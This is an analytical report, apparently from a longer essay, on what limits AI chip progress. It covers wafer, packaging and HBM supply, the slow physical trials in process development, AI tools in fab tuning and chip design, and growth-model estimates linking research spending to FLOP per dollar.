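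|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

The chip packaging business was young enough to grow quickly from a small base by building new capacity. Other companies can also do some of the packaging. NVIDIA has sent some work to the contractor Amkor, and Google and Amazon are starting to use a rival technique from Intel.

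The slowdown in 2026 may reflect a limited supply of 3 nm wafers rather than difficulty expanding packaging. SemiAnalysis says TSMC plans its packaging capacity around how many 3 nm wafers it can make, because extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. In March, SemiAnalysis thought the packaging shortage was easing, but Chen still reported one in September.

### Whether a young business still has easy gains

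Someone who expects hardware to accelerate could argue that the wafer limit matters less for a young business because its designs can still improve a lot. Google and Amazon make chips specifically for AI, and Deloitte says each new generation of AI chips is substantially more efficient. If total wafers grew by 14% a year and better designs got 30% more computing power from each wafer, computing power would still grow by 48% a year after AI had stopped taking capacity from other products. The 30% is illustrative, and it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement will be easy.

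Better designs can also make the memory shortage worse. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra will need about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Even if HBM supply doubled, it would be enough for only about half as many Rubin Ultras as Rubins today, though each would do more work. Designs that need less memory would therefore help more than their raw speed alone would lead one to expect.

High prices should also attract new suppliers. Samsung is already making some of Tesla's AI chips and has joined NVIDIA's supply chain for data centres. Intel has the support of the American government, which gives customers another reason to use its fabs. Both companies already have fabs, so they could add to the supply of AI chips sooner than a newcomer. But moving a design to another foundry takes work, and SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC is still clearly ahead in technology.

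Memory buyers have fewer alternatives. Even Micron, which has made memory for decades, lagged its two rivals in reaching the speeds NVIDIA wanted for HBM4. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them, but the lines would still take years to build.

Existing memory makers have so far expanded cautiously. Deloitte expected the industry's capital spending on DRAM to rise by only 14% in 2026. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, about a third more than in 2025, but that is less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone. It also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of this comes from a one-off gain on another investment.

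Kwak thinks the industry is becoming less prone to booms and slumps. He said in Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030* that memory makers used to sell standard chips but now adapt many products to particular customers, so they know more about future demand. If he is right, they should become more willing to build early. But a customised chip is harder to sell to someone else if the customer cancels, so makers may want firm contracts first.

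### How to tell when the borrowing has ended

The clearest sign would be that AI's share of all leading-edge wafers levels off and growth in AI wafers slows to the growth rate of total capacity. The count should combine 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm, since AI could run out of room to expand on one node and then start taking capacity from phones on another. Epoch AI already makes quarterly estimates for 3 nm and 5 nm.

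For memory, the equivalent figure is HBM's share of DRAM wafers. If that share stopped rising while AI companies were still short of HBM, they would no longer be getting more HBM by displacing ordinary memory.

Sales figures could hide both changes. TechNode reported in June that 3 nm prices might rise 15% in the second half of 2026. That price rise and 14% more wafers would together increase revenue by 31%, so the business could still appear to be growing rapidly after most of the borrowing had ended.

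Growth in computing power should also slow unless something else replaces the borrowed capacity. If computing power kept doubling every year after both shares had levelled off, better designs or faster construction would have to be making up the difference, and the case that hardware is slow to accelerate would be much weaker.

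## How far chip research depends on physical experiments

Once AI can no longer take factory space from other products, more of its growth in computing power has to come from research. Engineers do most chip design on computers. But in *process development*, which means working out how to manufacture smaller or better features, they have to make wafers to learn whether their ideas work.

### One round of trial and error

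Suppose a chipmaker wants to etch deeper, narrower holes. An engineer changes the etching recipe, which includes settings such as gas flow, pressure, power and temperature. The fab processes test wafers with the new recipe. The engineer then measures the holes under an electron microscope, works out what went wrong and chooses new settings.

If only one step has changed, engineers can skip most of the others on the test wafers, and a round may take just days. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, put the cost of one such experiment at more than $1,000. Engineers typically try about a hundred combinations of settings out of potentially trillions.

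Good settings for one step don't guarantee a working chip, so the fab also has to send wafers through the whole process, which takes months. It starts new batches before earlier ones finish, so results arrive regularly, but each reflects a decision from months earlier. If a fab starts a batch every week and each batch takes 15 weeks, about 15 batches may contain the same mistake by the time anyone discovers it.

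### Why simulation doesn't replace the wafers

Yield depends on tiny failure rates across many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, about 37% of the chips work, compared with about 90% if each step ruins one in ten thousand. To predict yield, a simulation has to be accurate enough to distinguish those two failure rates and capture how the steps affect each other. Kanarik and colleagues describe the microscopic interactions between the wafer, the plasma and the parts of the machine as too numerous to count.

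Some faults are also too rare to show up in a small trial. A batch usually has 25 wafers, or about 2,500 large processors. If a fault affects one processor in 10,000, the batch has only a 22% chance of containing at least one example. A fab that makes 1,000 wafers a day would produce about ten examples daily. Engineers can add a fault to a simulation once they know about it, but they often learn about it from production.

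Chips have to last for years, so engineers test their reliability by running them at high temperature and voltage, which ages them faster. Even so, a common test takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. AI could analyse the results in minutes, but it could shorten the test only if engineers trusted a model of ageing enough to stop early.

Simulation still makes many physical trials unnecessary by ruling out bad ideas. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists several ways to combine AI with physics-based simulators, such as predicting a device's properties from its design. But predicting how one transistor behaves is much easier than predicting which of the billions on a chip will fail.

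### Most of a wafer's time in the fab is waiting

*Cycle time* is the time a batch spends in the fab, and engineers measure it in days per layer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7 nm production began, an average fab took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best took 0.8. At those rates, a 28 nm chip took about 40 days, a 14 or 10 nm chip took 60, and a 7 nm chip was projected to take 80 to 85. Machines had become faster, but the number of steps had grown more quickly.

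SEMI's *From Latency to Reaction* (2025) estimates that cycle times have also grown since 2020, by 14.8% a year, which would double them in five years. Some of that growth may come from complex chips making up a larger share of what fabs produce, so the time to make any particular chip may not have doubled.

The largest part of cycle time is waiting for a machine. In the simplest model of a queue, a batch's total time at a machine is

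processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 90% busy, a one-hour step takes ten hours on average. At 50%, it takes two. Real fabs schedule their work better than this, but they face the same trade-off. A chipmaker could speed up its experiments by leaving expensive machines idle half the time, and it would be more willing to do so if AI made faster research very valuable.

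Better scheduling can shorten production time without leaving machines idle. Samsung cut the time to make DRAM from more than 80 days to less than 30 between 1996 and 1999, according to *SLIM*, an account of the scheduling system the company introduced in all its fabs. A chipmaker can make this kind of gain only once, and today's leading fabs have presumably made much of it already.

Batches also cause delays because no wafer can move on until the others have finished. A lithography machine may need one minute per wafer, but the batch can take 45 minutes. The Japanese start-up Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time throughout its fab. It claims that this will cut cycle time from a typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent work (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Slides by Rapidus's Ishimaru show a similar saving of up to 60%, but that figure comes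 from a simulation presented in 2000.

The best evidence so far that single-wafer processing can be fast comes from Rapidus, which had working 2 nm transistors 12 days after its first batch entered the fab, according to a talk by its chief executive (Converge Digest, 2025). But the fab was nearly empty, and a transistor test probably needs far fewer layers than a finished chip. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* notes that single-wafer processing lowers the output of some machines and raises costs. It might even lengthen cycle times in full production, so the method may suit research better than mass production.

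### What chipmakers learn from production

Chipmakers keep learning after a process enters production. Economists call this *learning by doing* and usually measure it by how much costs fall each time cumulative output doubles. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992 and found that costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling. Most of the saving came from higher yield. As many as 90% of the chips could be faulty early in a chip's life, and experience could bring that below 10%.

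If costs fall 20% each time cumulative output doubles, a chipmaker has to make about 8.6 times its first month's output to halve its costs. If it makes the same number of wafers every month, it reaches that total in the ninth month. The next halving takes more than five years, because each doubling requires as many new wafers as the company has already made.

These figures don't show that the number of wafers determines how fast costs fall. Engineers were studying the wafers all along, and AI might learn more from each one. If AI raised the saving from 20% to 30% per doubling, the chipmaker would halve its costs in under four months, but it would still have to make the wafers that AI learned from.

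It is less clear how much a chipmaker has to relearn for each new process. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped with the next in only two of the seven generations. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found that experience carried over widely for another kind of memory chip. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found that learning effects in DRAM were smaller after allowing for companies that make several products at once, and were strongest early in a product's life.

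*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant estimate for AI processors because it studies foundries, using data from 2004 to 2019. It estimates savings of about 22% per doubling and finds that experience with one technology helped a foundry with others. An AI system that had studied a foundry's past processes should therefore need fewer trials on the next one.

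The AI would need access to the foundry's records, though. Irwin and Klenow found that a company learned three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a competitor made. Much of the useful knowledge stays inside a few companies, so AI developers can't simply train on it.

### From the laboratory to the fab

The FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin in place of a flat channel, took more than two decades to reach production. Researchers at Hitachi described an early version in 1989, and a team at Berkeley built improved ones in the late 1990s. Intel demonstrated its own version in 2002 and began volume production in 2011. Funding and coordination with other companies explain little of that nine-year gap, because Intel had plenty of money and ran its own fabs. Intel had to learn how to make billions of identical fins. It also had little reason to switch until flat transistors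 leaked too much current, because they were still improving and cost less to make.

EUV lithography was held up more by physics. Researchers in Japan printed the first images in the mid-1980s, more than three decades before volume production. For much of the decade before volume production, the light source was too weak. ASML sent prototypes to research centres in 2006, and needed another 11 years to reach the 250 watts that chipmakers wanted. Its customers helped fund the work by investing in the company in 2012. Coordination also took time because mirrors, masks and light-sensitive coatings had to be ready together.

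The 2 nm process at Rapidus has a much shorter history, and its dates make it easier to separate the causes of delay. IBM announced the underlying technology in May 2021, and Rapidus plans to start mass production at least 77 months later, in the second half of its 2027 fiscal year. James gives the main dates in between.

| Stage | Months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's announcement to the start of construction, September 2023 | 28 | Coordination: founding a company, agreeing a partnership, planning the fab |
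| Start of construction to working transistors, July 2025 | 22 | Building and equipping the fab |
| Working transistors to planned mass production | At least 27 | Yield, reliability and preparation for customers |

Each stage accounts for roughly a third of the total. The stages overlap. For example, Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in New York to learn the process while the fab was under construction. Money is a problem throughout. Japan plans to provide about ¥2.9 trillion of the roughly ¥5 trillion that Rapidus needs to reach stable production.

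TSMC began volume production of its own 2 nm process in late 2025. It skipped most of the first stage because it already had experience and sites. So if AI made physical trials unnecessary, an established chipmaker would save a larger share of its development time than a newcomer.

### How much faster analysis helps

As the Samsung engineer pointed out, faster analysis doesn't make wafers come out sooner. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speed-up is

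1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose one round of process development takes three months of wafer processing and one month of analysis, so f is a quarter. Making the analysis 100 times faster speeds up the round by a factor of only 1.33, and instant analysis would barely improve on that.

AI could also choose better experiments, so engineers would need fewer rounds. The table is based on the assumption that a new process takes six consecutive rounds today.

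| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1 |
| Analysis 100 times faster | 18 months | 1.33 |
| Half as many rounds | 12 months | 2 |
| Both | 9 months | 2.7 |
| Both, with wafer processing also twice as fast | 4.5 months | 5.3 |

Halving the number of rounds helps more than any improvement in analysis, and the two gains multiply. A richer chipmaker could also run more experiments in parallel. It could test 50 ideas in one round instead of ten at a time over five rounds. Parallel trials help less when the right next experiment depends on the result of the last. They also require more machines, which are scarce when chips are in short supply.

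### What AI has done in process development

Kanarik and colleagues compared engineers with algorithms in a simulated etching task. Testing cost $1,000 per recipe, plus $1,000 per batch. The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three algorithms, starting with no knowledge of etching, beat that cost in only 13 of 300 attempts. When this engineer did the early work and the best algorithm finished the job, the typical cost fell to $52,000. If the engineer handed over too early, costs were more likely to rise than fall.

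Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. The engineers tested an average of four recipes per batch and the algorithms tested one, so spending $20,000 would take an engineer four rounds and an algorithm ten. The cheaper method could therefore be slower if each round took weeks.

The algorithms in that study lacked the engineers' knowledge of where to start looking. Language models might supply it, because they are trained on textbooks and can consult manuals. *VPEvolve* (2026) gave a language model process manuals and a commercial tool for adjusting masks so that they print the intended shapes. With ten evaluations per case, its recipes had a smaller worst-case error than those from seven other methods on both layers tested. But the test used a benchmark based on a 45 nm process, many generations behind the leading edge, and software scored the results without printing a wafer.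 *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) also uses simulation to test how well such models choose settings for depositing very thin films.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) goes further by using a real machine. An AI agent read a laboratory's past calibration records, wrote recipes for depositing layers of ruthenium and carbon, and ran them through a system with safety checks. The researchers set a 3% limit on error in advance and measured four samples, which is too few to show how reliable the agent is. They also found 16 ways the agent's connection to the machine could fail, and the laboratory's records were incomplete and partly out of date. A fab would face similar problems with hundreds of machines.

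The strongest industrial result comes from cutting finished wafers into chips. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose 11 settings on a laser cutting machine. Experts usually need two to four weeks to choose these settings for a new product. On production wafers, the algorithm's process cut 34% faster than the experts' and left the chips just as strong, with only a technician operating the machine. Several of the researchers work for ASMPT, which makes the machine, so an independent replication would be useful.

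The algorithm still learned by cutting real wafers. It limited expensive strength tests by checking each cut under a microscope first and breaking chips only when the cut looked promising. Laser cutting also gives quick feedback because it comes after the months of processing, whereas a mistake in an early transistor layer may stay hidden until the wafer is almost finished.

AI has done more for the computing that supports chip manufacturing than for manufacturing itself. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites claims by NVIDIA, TSMC and the software company Synopsys that they made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. He also cites an industry analysis that found selected uses of AI in fabs raised equipment throughput by 3 to 5%. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with AI speeding up calculation far more than wafer processing.

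### Chip design and the AlphaChip dispute

A design team can test an idea without a fab. Engineers write code that describes what the circuit should do, simulate the circuit, check it for errors (*verification*), and plan where its parts will go on the chip. AI can try thousands of versions of a design in the time a fab needs to finish one wafer.

The best-known example is AlphaChip, Google's system for placing large blocks such as memory on a chip. The method, which Google published in *Nature* in 2021, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying many layouts and receiving a score for each. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a defence of the system by its creators, Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three further generations of its TPU processors and in other chips.

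Academic critics compared AlphaChip with *simulated annealing*, a decades-old method that makes random changes and applies a gradually stricter test for keeping them. Google's researchers objected that AlphaChip hadn't been trained properly in an earlier comparison, which had also departed from the published method. A revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) addressed part of this objection by training AlphaChip both from scratch and from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. Simulated annealing still produced better layouts with much less computation. In a test with 532 blocks on a 7 nm process, it did better on both measures of layout quality.

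Google's use of AlphaChip shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough for real chips, but not that simulated annealing would have done worse. Anyone can inspect the critics' tests, but those tests don't include Google's own chip designs. On the public evidence, AlphaChip is useful, but its advantage over older methods is unproven. Even if it were clearly better, it would have improved only one step of chip design.

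Claims about verification are larger and harder to check. Wang reports that Cadence, which sells chip-design software, claims up to 10 times higher productivity, and that Synopsys claims up to 50 times faster production of checked design code. Cadence also says one checking task fell from five weeks to less than a day. These are vendors' figures for selected tasks, and none measures how long a whole chip took. Wang notes that AI still struggles on benchmarks for repairing hardware bugs and for taking a design through several stages.

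Better verification could reduce physical trials as well as design time. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects worked correctly the first time they were manufactured. If each failure adds six months, raising the success rate from 14% to 50% would cut the average delay from about five months to three, even if the fab worked no faster. A vendor sponsored the survey and companies reported their own results, but it suggests that many errors remain to be caught.

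### Could development cycles shrink to a third?

Chen (2026) argues in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that chip development could soon take a third as long as it does today. He is a senior architect at Tenstorrent, which designs AI chips and is working with Rapidus on one. He writes that teams now fix in days design problems that used to take weeks or even three months, and that the time to get a test chip back is starting to fall from months to days. He expects many advanced chips to take six to nine months to develop in total. He gives no data and mostly describes chip design.

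His six to nine months would leave little time to fix mistakes. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, and final assembly and testing can add four to eight, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components. Together, these steps can take about four to six and a half months, not including design. A nine-month project is possible if the first version works and the fab has capacity, but one failed version would usually push it past nine months.

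Wang's calculations are also less optimistic. He imagines a project in which design takes 15% of the time, verification 35%, integration and physical checks 20%, manufacturing 20%, and testing the finished chip 10%. Under modest, middling and very favourable assumptions about AI, the whole project becomes 1.16, 1.47 or 2 times faster. He made up the inputs to illustrate the calculation, so these aren't forecasts. In his example, manufacturing and final testing take 30% of the original time. If those stages didn't get faster, a company would have to do everything else about 21 times faster to finish the project in a third of the time.

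Samsung's improvement in the 1990s shows that manufacturing time can also shrink a lot. If Rapidus delivers 50-day wafers in volume, Chen's estimate will look much more reasonable for new designs on an existing process. For the estimate to hold for a new process, development time in the earlier six-round example would have to fall from 24 months to eight. Halving the number of rounds and making analysis almost instant would nearly achieve that, but no one has yet shown that AI can do both on a leading-edge process.

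According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, reaching commercial yield takes about a year at advanced nodes, compared with three to six months at older ones, and Rapidus wants to return to the shorter time. The company plans to measure every wafer and adjust the process as it goes, so success would mainly be early evidence that faster trials speed up learning.

To show that AI can do without most trials, a chipmaker would need to record the AI's predictions of the yield and main causes of failure before running a new process, then compare them with the finished wafers. If the predictions proved accurate across several new processes, engineers could safely skip many trials. The most convincing result would be a new leading-edge node that reached normal production yield after one or two full rounds of wafers, passed the usual reliability tests, and then kept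 that yield at thousands of wafers a day.

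## How research spending turns into better chips

Physical trials limit how fast one round of research can go, but a richer industry could still hire more engineers and test more ideas at once. The return on that spending depends on how much a given amount of research improves FLOP per dollar and how quickly the total amount of research can grow.

### The growth model

Economists often describe research with a *semi-endogenous growth model*. In this model, progress comes from research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs more and more research. The main assumption is that each time cumulative research input doubles, the technology doubles r times.

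Suppose the chip industry has spent $1 trillion on research in its whole history, and r is 5. By the time the total reaches $2 trillion, FLOP per dollar has doubled five times and is 32 times higher. Each doubling costs about 15% more than the one before, so the first costs $149 billion and the fifth costs $259 billion. The next five together cost $2 trillion.

In symbols,

A = k × C^r

where A is FLOP per dollar, C is cumulative research input and k is a constant. It follows that

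growth rate of A = r × growth rate of C

If r is 5 and cumulative research grows at a continuous rate of 6% a year, FLOP per dollar grows at 30%.

### Why chip research had to grow 18-fold

The best-known evidence on chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper studies Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average pay of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

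The number of researchers working to improve chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about the same rate. Each doubling of density therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The 2020 version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", published in the *American Economic Review*, gives the same figure.

The multiple depends on whose research you count. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give 8 to 26. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth.

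The same data give a high r despite the 18-fold rise in research effort. Density doubled about 21 or 22 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5. The industry-wide alternatives give values from about 4.6 to 7.3.

Bloom and colleagues write the model in a different form:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

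Here A is transistor density, S is yearly research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. Adding up S over the years gives the earlier formula, with r equal to 1/β. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole American economy, so r is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the economy. Chip research has become much harder mainly because the industry has done so much of it and made so much progress.

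Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, argues that the next doubling of chip density unsurprisingly takes many more researchers than the first, because it would add as much density as all the earlier doublings combined. By its rough count, density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times denser.

### Davidson's estimates of r

Transistor density isn't the same as FLOP per dollar, so Davidson made his own estimates for his 2023 takeoff model. He took research spending from Bloom and colleagues' data, adjusted it for inflation, and compared its cumulative growth with the growth of FLOP per dollar.

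| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He chose 5.2 as his central estimate because most AI runs on graphics chips. At that value, each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 14% more research than the one before.

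A weakness of the estimate for graphics chips is that it compares the progress of one kind of chip with research spending across the whole industry. NVIDIA's own research budget grew by about 14% a year from 2005 to 2021. If that were the relevant spending, r would be only about 2.

Davidson thinks AI chip design is the more relevant category of research over short periods, when engineers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Over longer periods, progress also depends on the rest of the industry, and perhaps on materials science. A forecaster can use either category but has to use it consistently. It would be wrong to take an r of 5.2 from the slow growth of the whole industry's research and then multiply it by the rapid growth of NVIDIA's research.

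### Why faster-growing budgets take a decade to matter

Davidson guesses that after the "wake up" in his model, spending on chip research would grow by about 17% a year. He would be surprised by growth below 8% or above 35%. For comparison, American defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base.

If cumulative research also grew at 17%, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, and double about every nine months. But cumulative research includes decades of past work, so it can't speed up as quickly as the yearly budget.

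Suppose yearly research has grown at 5% for a long time and now stands at 1 unit a year. Cumulative research is then 1/0.05, or 20 units. From today, yearly research grows at 17%. After t years it is e^(0.17t), and the cumulative total is

C = 20 + (e^(0.17t) − 1) / 0.17

The growth rate of cumulative research is the research done each year divided by the total so far. After five years, the industry does 2.34 units of research a year and the total is 27.9 units, so the total is growing by about 8% a year (2.34/27.9).

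| Years after the change | Research per year | Cumulative research | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 46.3 | 12% | 61% |
| 15 | 12.8 | 89.5 | 14% | 74% |

The last column is the unrounded growth of cumulative research multiplied by 5.2. After 15 years, FLOP per dollar is still growing more slowly than its eventual rate of 88%.

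The difference in the chips themselves is even smaller at first. After one year, FLOP per dollar is less than 2% higher than it would have been if research had kept growing at 5%. It is 16% higher after three years, 53% higher after five, and almost six times as high after ten. A takeoff that lasted two or three years would therefore get very little from research budgets that merely started growing faster.

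### What a sudden jump in research would do

Davidson himself gives the best reply to this argument. He worries that his model is too conservative because it lets research spending grow faster but doesn't let it jump. In the example, the industry has done 20 units of research in total. If it suddenly tripled its yearly research from 1 unit to 3, cumulative research would grow at 15% a year instead of 5%, and FLOP per dollar at 78% instead of 26%.

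After three years, FLOP per dollar would be about 3.6 times what it would have been without the jump, even if research went back to growing at 5% a year. Most of the lag in the table comes from assuming that budgets rise smoothly.

The effect of a single jump fades, though, because each further year of research makes less difference as the total grows. If yearly research grew at only 5% after the jump, growth in FLOP per dollar would fall from 78% to 54% after five years and 44% after ten. To hold it near 78%, the industry would have to keep raising its research by about 15% a year.

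The model also leaves out the delay between research and better chips. A new design takes several years, and a new manufacturing technique often takes much longer. If the average delay were three years, the 3.6-fold gain would arrive six years after the jump.

### Whether money can buy the jump

The money might not be hard to find. Davidson puts the chip industry's research spending at about $70 billion a year when he was writing. Tripling that would cost another $140 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five largest cloud companies are forecast to invest in 2026. He adds that a developer about to spend $1 trillion on computing power for one AI system could sensibly spend $500 billion on research that doubled FLOP per dollar.

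Finding enough specialists would be harder. Someone who knows how to improve an EUV light source or work out why a transistor failed has usually spent years learning to do it. If every company tried to triple its staff at once, they would mostly hire each other's engineers at higher pay. If pay rose by half, a tripled budget would buy only twice as much research.

Companies can also recruit from other fields. Davidson notes that the number of papers on COVID-19 rose almost a hundredfold in the first half of 2020, which suggests that scientists can change subjects quickly when they have a strong reason. He doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as the experts. Many newcomers to COVID-19 research could also start work with a computer and public data, while a newcomer to chip manufacturing needs access to a fab and its records.

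Even with enough good engineers, doubling the number of researchers doesn't double progress. Several teams may pursue the same idea, or need a result that another team hasn't produced yet. Economists call this the *stepping on toes* effect. They represent it by raising yearly research effort to a power λ (lambda), which is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way.

This effect considerably reduces the gain from a sudden increase in research effort. If λ is 0.75, tripling effort produces only 3^0.75, or about 2.3, times as much useful research. Growth in FLOP per dollar then rises from 26% to 59%, rather than to the 78% expected if useful research also tripled. If pay also rises, so that tripling the budget only doubles research effort, the industry gets about 1.7 times as much useful research, and FLOP per dollar grows at 44%.

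Nobody knows the right value of λ. Bloom and colleagues mostly assume that it is 1 and use 0.75 as a check. They argue that duplication and a shortage of talent could matter if the industry tried to double its research within a year, but should matter less if research grew gradually. So λ is probably lowest when research jumps suddenly, which is the case forecasters want to use it for.

Test fab capacity is another limit. Testing a manufacturing idea takes machine time and wafers, and during a chip shortage the same machines could be making chips for customers. A company could triple its number of engineers within a year or two and still be unable to test all their ideas until it built more research capacity.

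AI researchers would remove the hiring problem but make the shortage of test fabs worse. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that useful research is proportional to the square root of each. Ten times as much thinking with the same number of experiments would then give 3.2 times as much useful research, a little more than the tripling in the example. If every idea needed a fixed number of trials, ten times as much thinking would give no gain. Chip design is probably closer to the first case, and process development to the second.

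### Research budgets and chip progress since 2021

Research budgets at two of the leading companies were already growing quickly before the AI boom. According to Davidson, ASML's grew by 17% a year and NVIDIA's by 19% from 2016 to 2021, while TSMC's grew by only 4 to 5%.

| Company | Period | Research spending | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025 | $3.9 billion to $12.9 billion | 30% |
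| ASML | 2021 to 2024 | €2.5 billion to €4.3 billion | 17% |
| TSMC | 2021 to 2024 | NT$125 billion to NT$204 billion | 16% |

Research spending at ASML and TSMC grew at very close to Davidson's 17%, but his figure is adjusted for inflation and theirs are not. Inflation was unusually high in those years, so their real growth was somewhat slower. Research across the whole industry probably grew more slowly than at these two companies, because some of the engineers they hired came from other chip companies.

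NVIDIA's figures are the best available guide to how fast research spending could jump. The company had plenty of money and a very strong reason to improve its chips, and it still took about four years to triple its research spending. If the whole industry did the same, starting from the 5% growth in the example, cumulative research would be growing at 11% by the fourth year and FLOP per dollar at 57%. FLOP per dollar would grow at 40% with 17% growth in budgets, and at 78% if budgets tripled overnight. NVIDIA could also hire from the rest of the industry, an advantage the industry as a whole wouldn't have.

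FLOP per dollar has improved faster than Davidson's model predicted. In 2023, the model implied that growth would slow during the 2020s because research spending was growing more slowly than in earlier decades. With an r of 5.2 and cumulative research growing at 4 to 5% a year, FLOP per dollar should have grown at 21 to 26% a year. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from early 2023 to the end of 2025 rose by about 49% a year (plausible range 36 to 66%), which is a continuous rate of 40%, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

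Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. NVIDIA's older H100 gave just 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, and that gain came from price cuts and inflation. A forecaster would therefore have underestimated the longer-term rate of progress from 2023 data alone and overestimated it from 2025 data alone.

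The 40% doesn't confirm the model, even though the model would predict almost exactly 40% growth by 2025 if the industry's research growth had risen from 5% to 17% in about 2021. Epoch AI also compares NVIDIA's P100, launched in 2016, with its GB300, which went on sale in 2025. The newer chip is about 37 times more cost-effective, which is also a continuous growth rate of about 40% a year over those nine years. On this comparison, progress in NVIDIA's AI chips has been fast for a decade and hasn't accelerated. Davidson had noted that his model might underestimate progress if research on AI chips was growing faster than chip research as a whole.

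The choice of measure also matters. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses theoretical peak speed for 32-bit numbers, although AI training typically uses shorter numbers that chips can process faster. Epoch AI's newer measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. Both measures use peak speed and purchase price, and leave out the cost of electricity and cooling. A chip can score well on either and still perform poorly for a developer if its memory is too slow to keep it supplied with data.

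Measured cost-effectiveness also depends on which prices are used. Epoch AI uses the selling price for NVIDIA's chips but the procurement cost for Google's and Amazon's, because those companies built them mainly for their own data centres. Google's TPU v6e appears about 2.5 times as cost-effective as NVIDIA's GB300, partly because its price doesn't include a margin like NVIDIA's. If buyers moved from NVIDIA's chips to Google's, average cost-effectiveness would rise even if neither company had learned anything new.

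### How far to trust r

In Davidson's data, cumulative research grew by 5.4% to 8.5% a year. Tripling research spending would raise that growth rate to 15%, well above the range the model was fitted to. The data also include no case where the whole industry suddenly tripled its research, so they can't be used to predict how well it would use the money.

The value of r has already changed within the data. If it had stayed at 7.1 after 2008, the slowdown in research would have reduced growth in FLOP per dollar from 61% to about 38%, but growth fell to 23%. With a constant r, the slowdown in research therefore explains only about three-fifths of the drop. The rest came from lower returns or from something the model leaves out.

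The model leaves out the effect of production volume. For most of the industry's history, research spending and chip output grew together. As output grew, chipmakers learned from making more wafers and could spread the cost of masks and machines over more chips. The model treats all of the gains over this period as the result of research. If some of them came from higher output, raising research spending alone would achieve less than r suggests.

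Physical limits are a bigger problem over a decade or more. In the example where research grows at 17%, FLOP per dollar rises almost 80-fold in the first ten years. Davidson and colleagues think today's type of chip can improve only about a hundredfold. Unless a new kind of chip is ready by then, there will be almost no room left for improvement just as the faster research begins to have a large effect. Davidson's full model therefore lets r fall towards zero as chips approach their limits, but nobody knows how early the fall begins.

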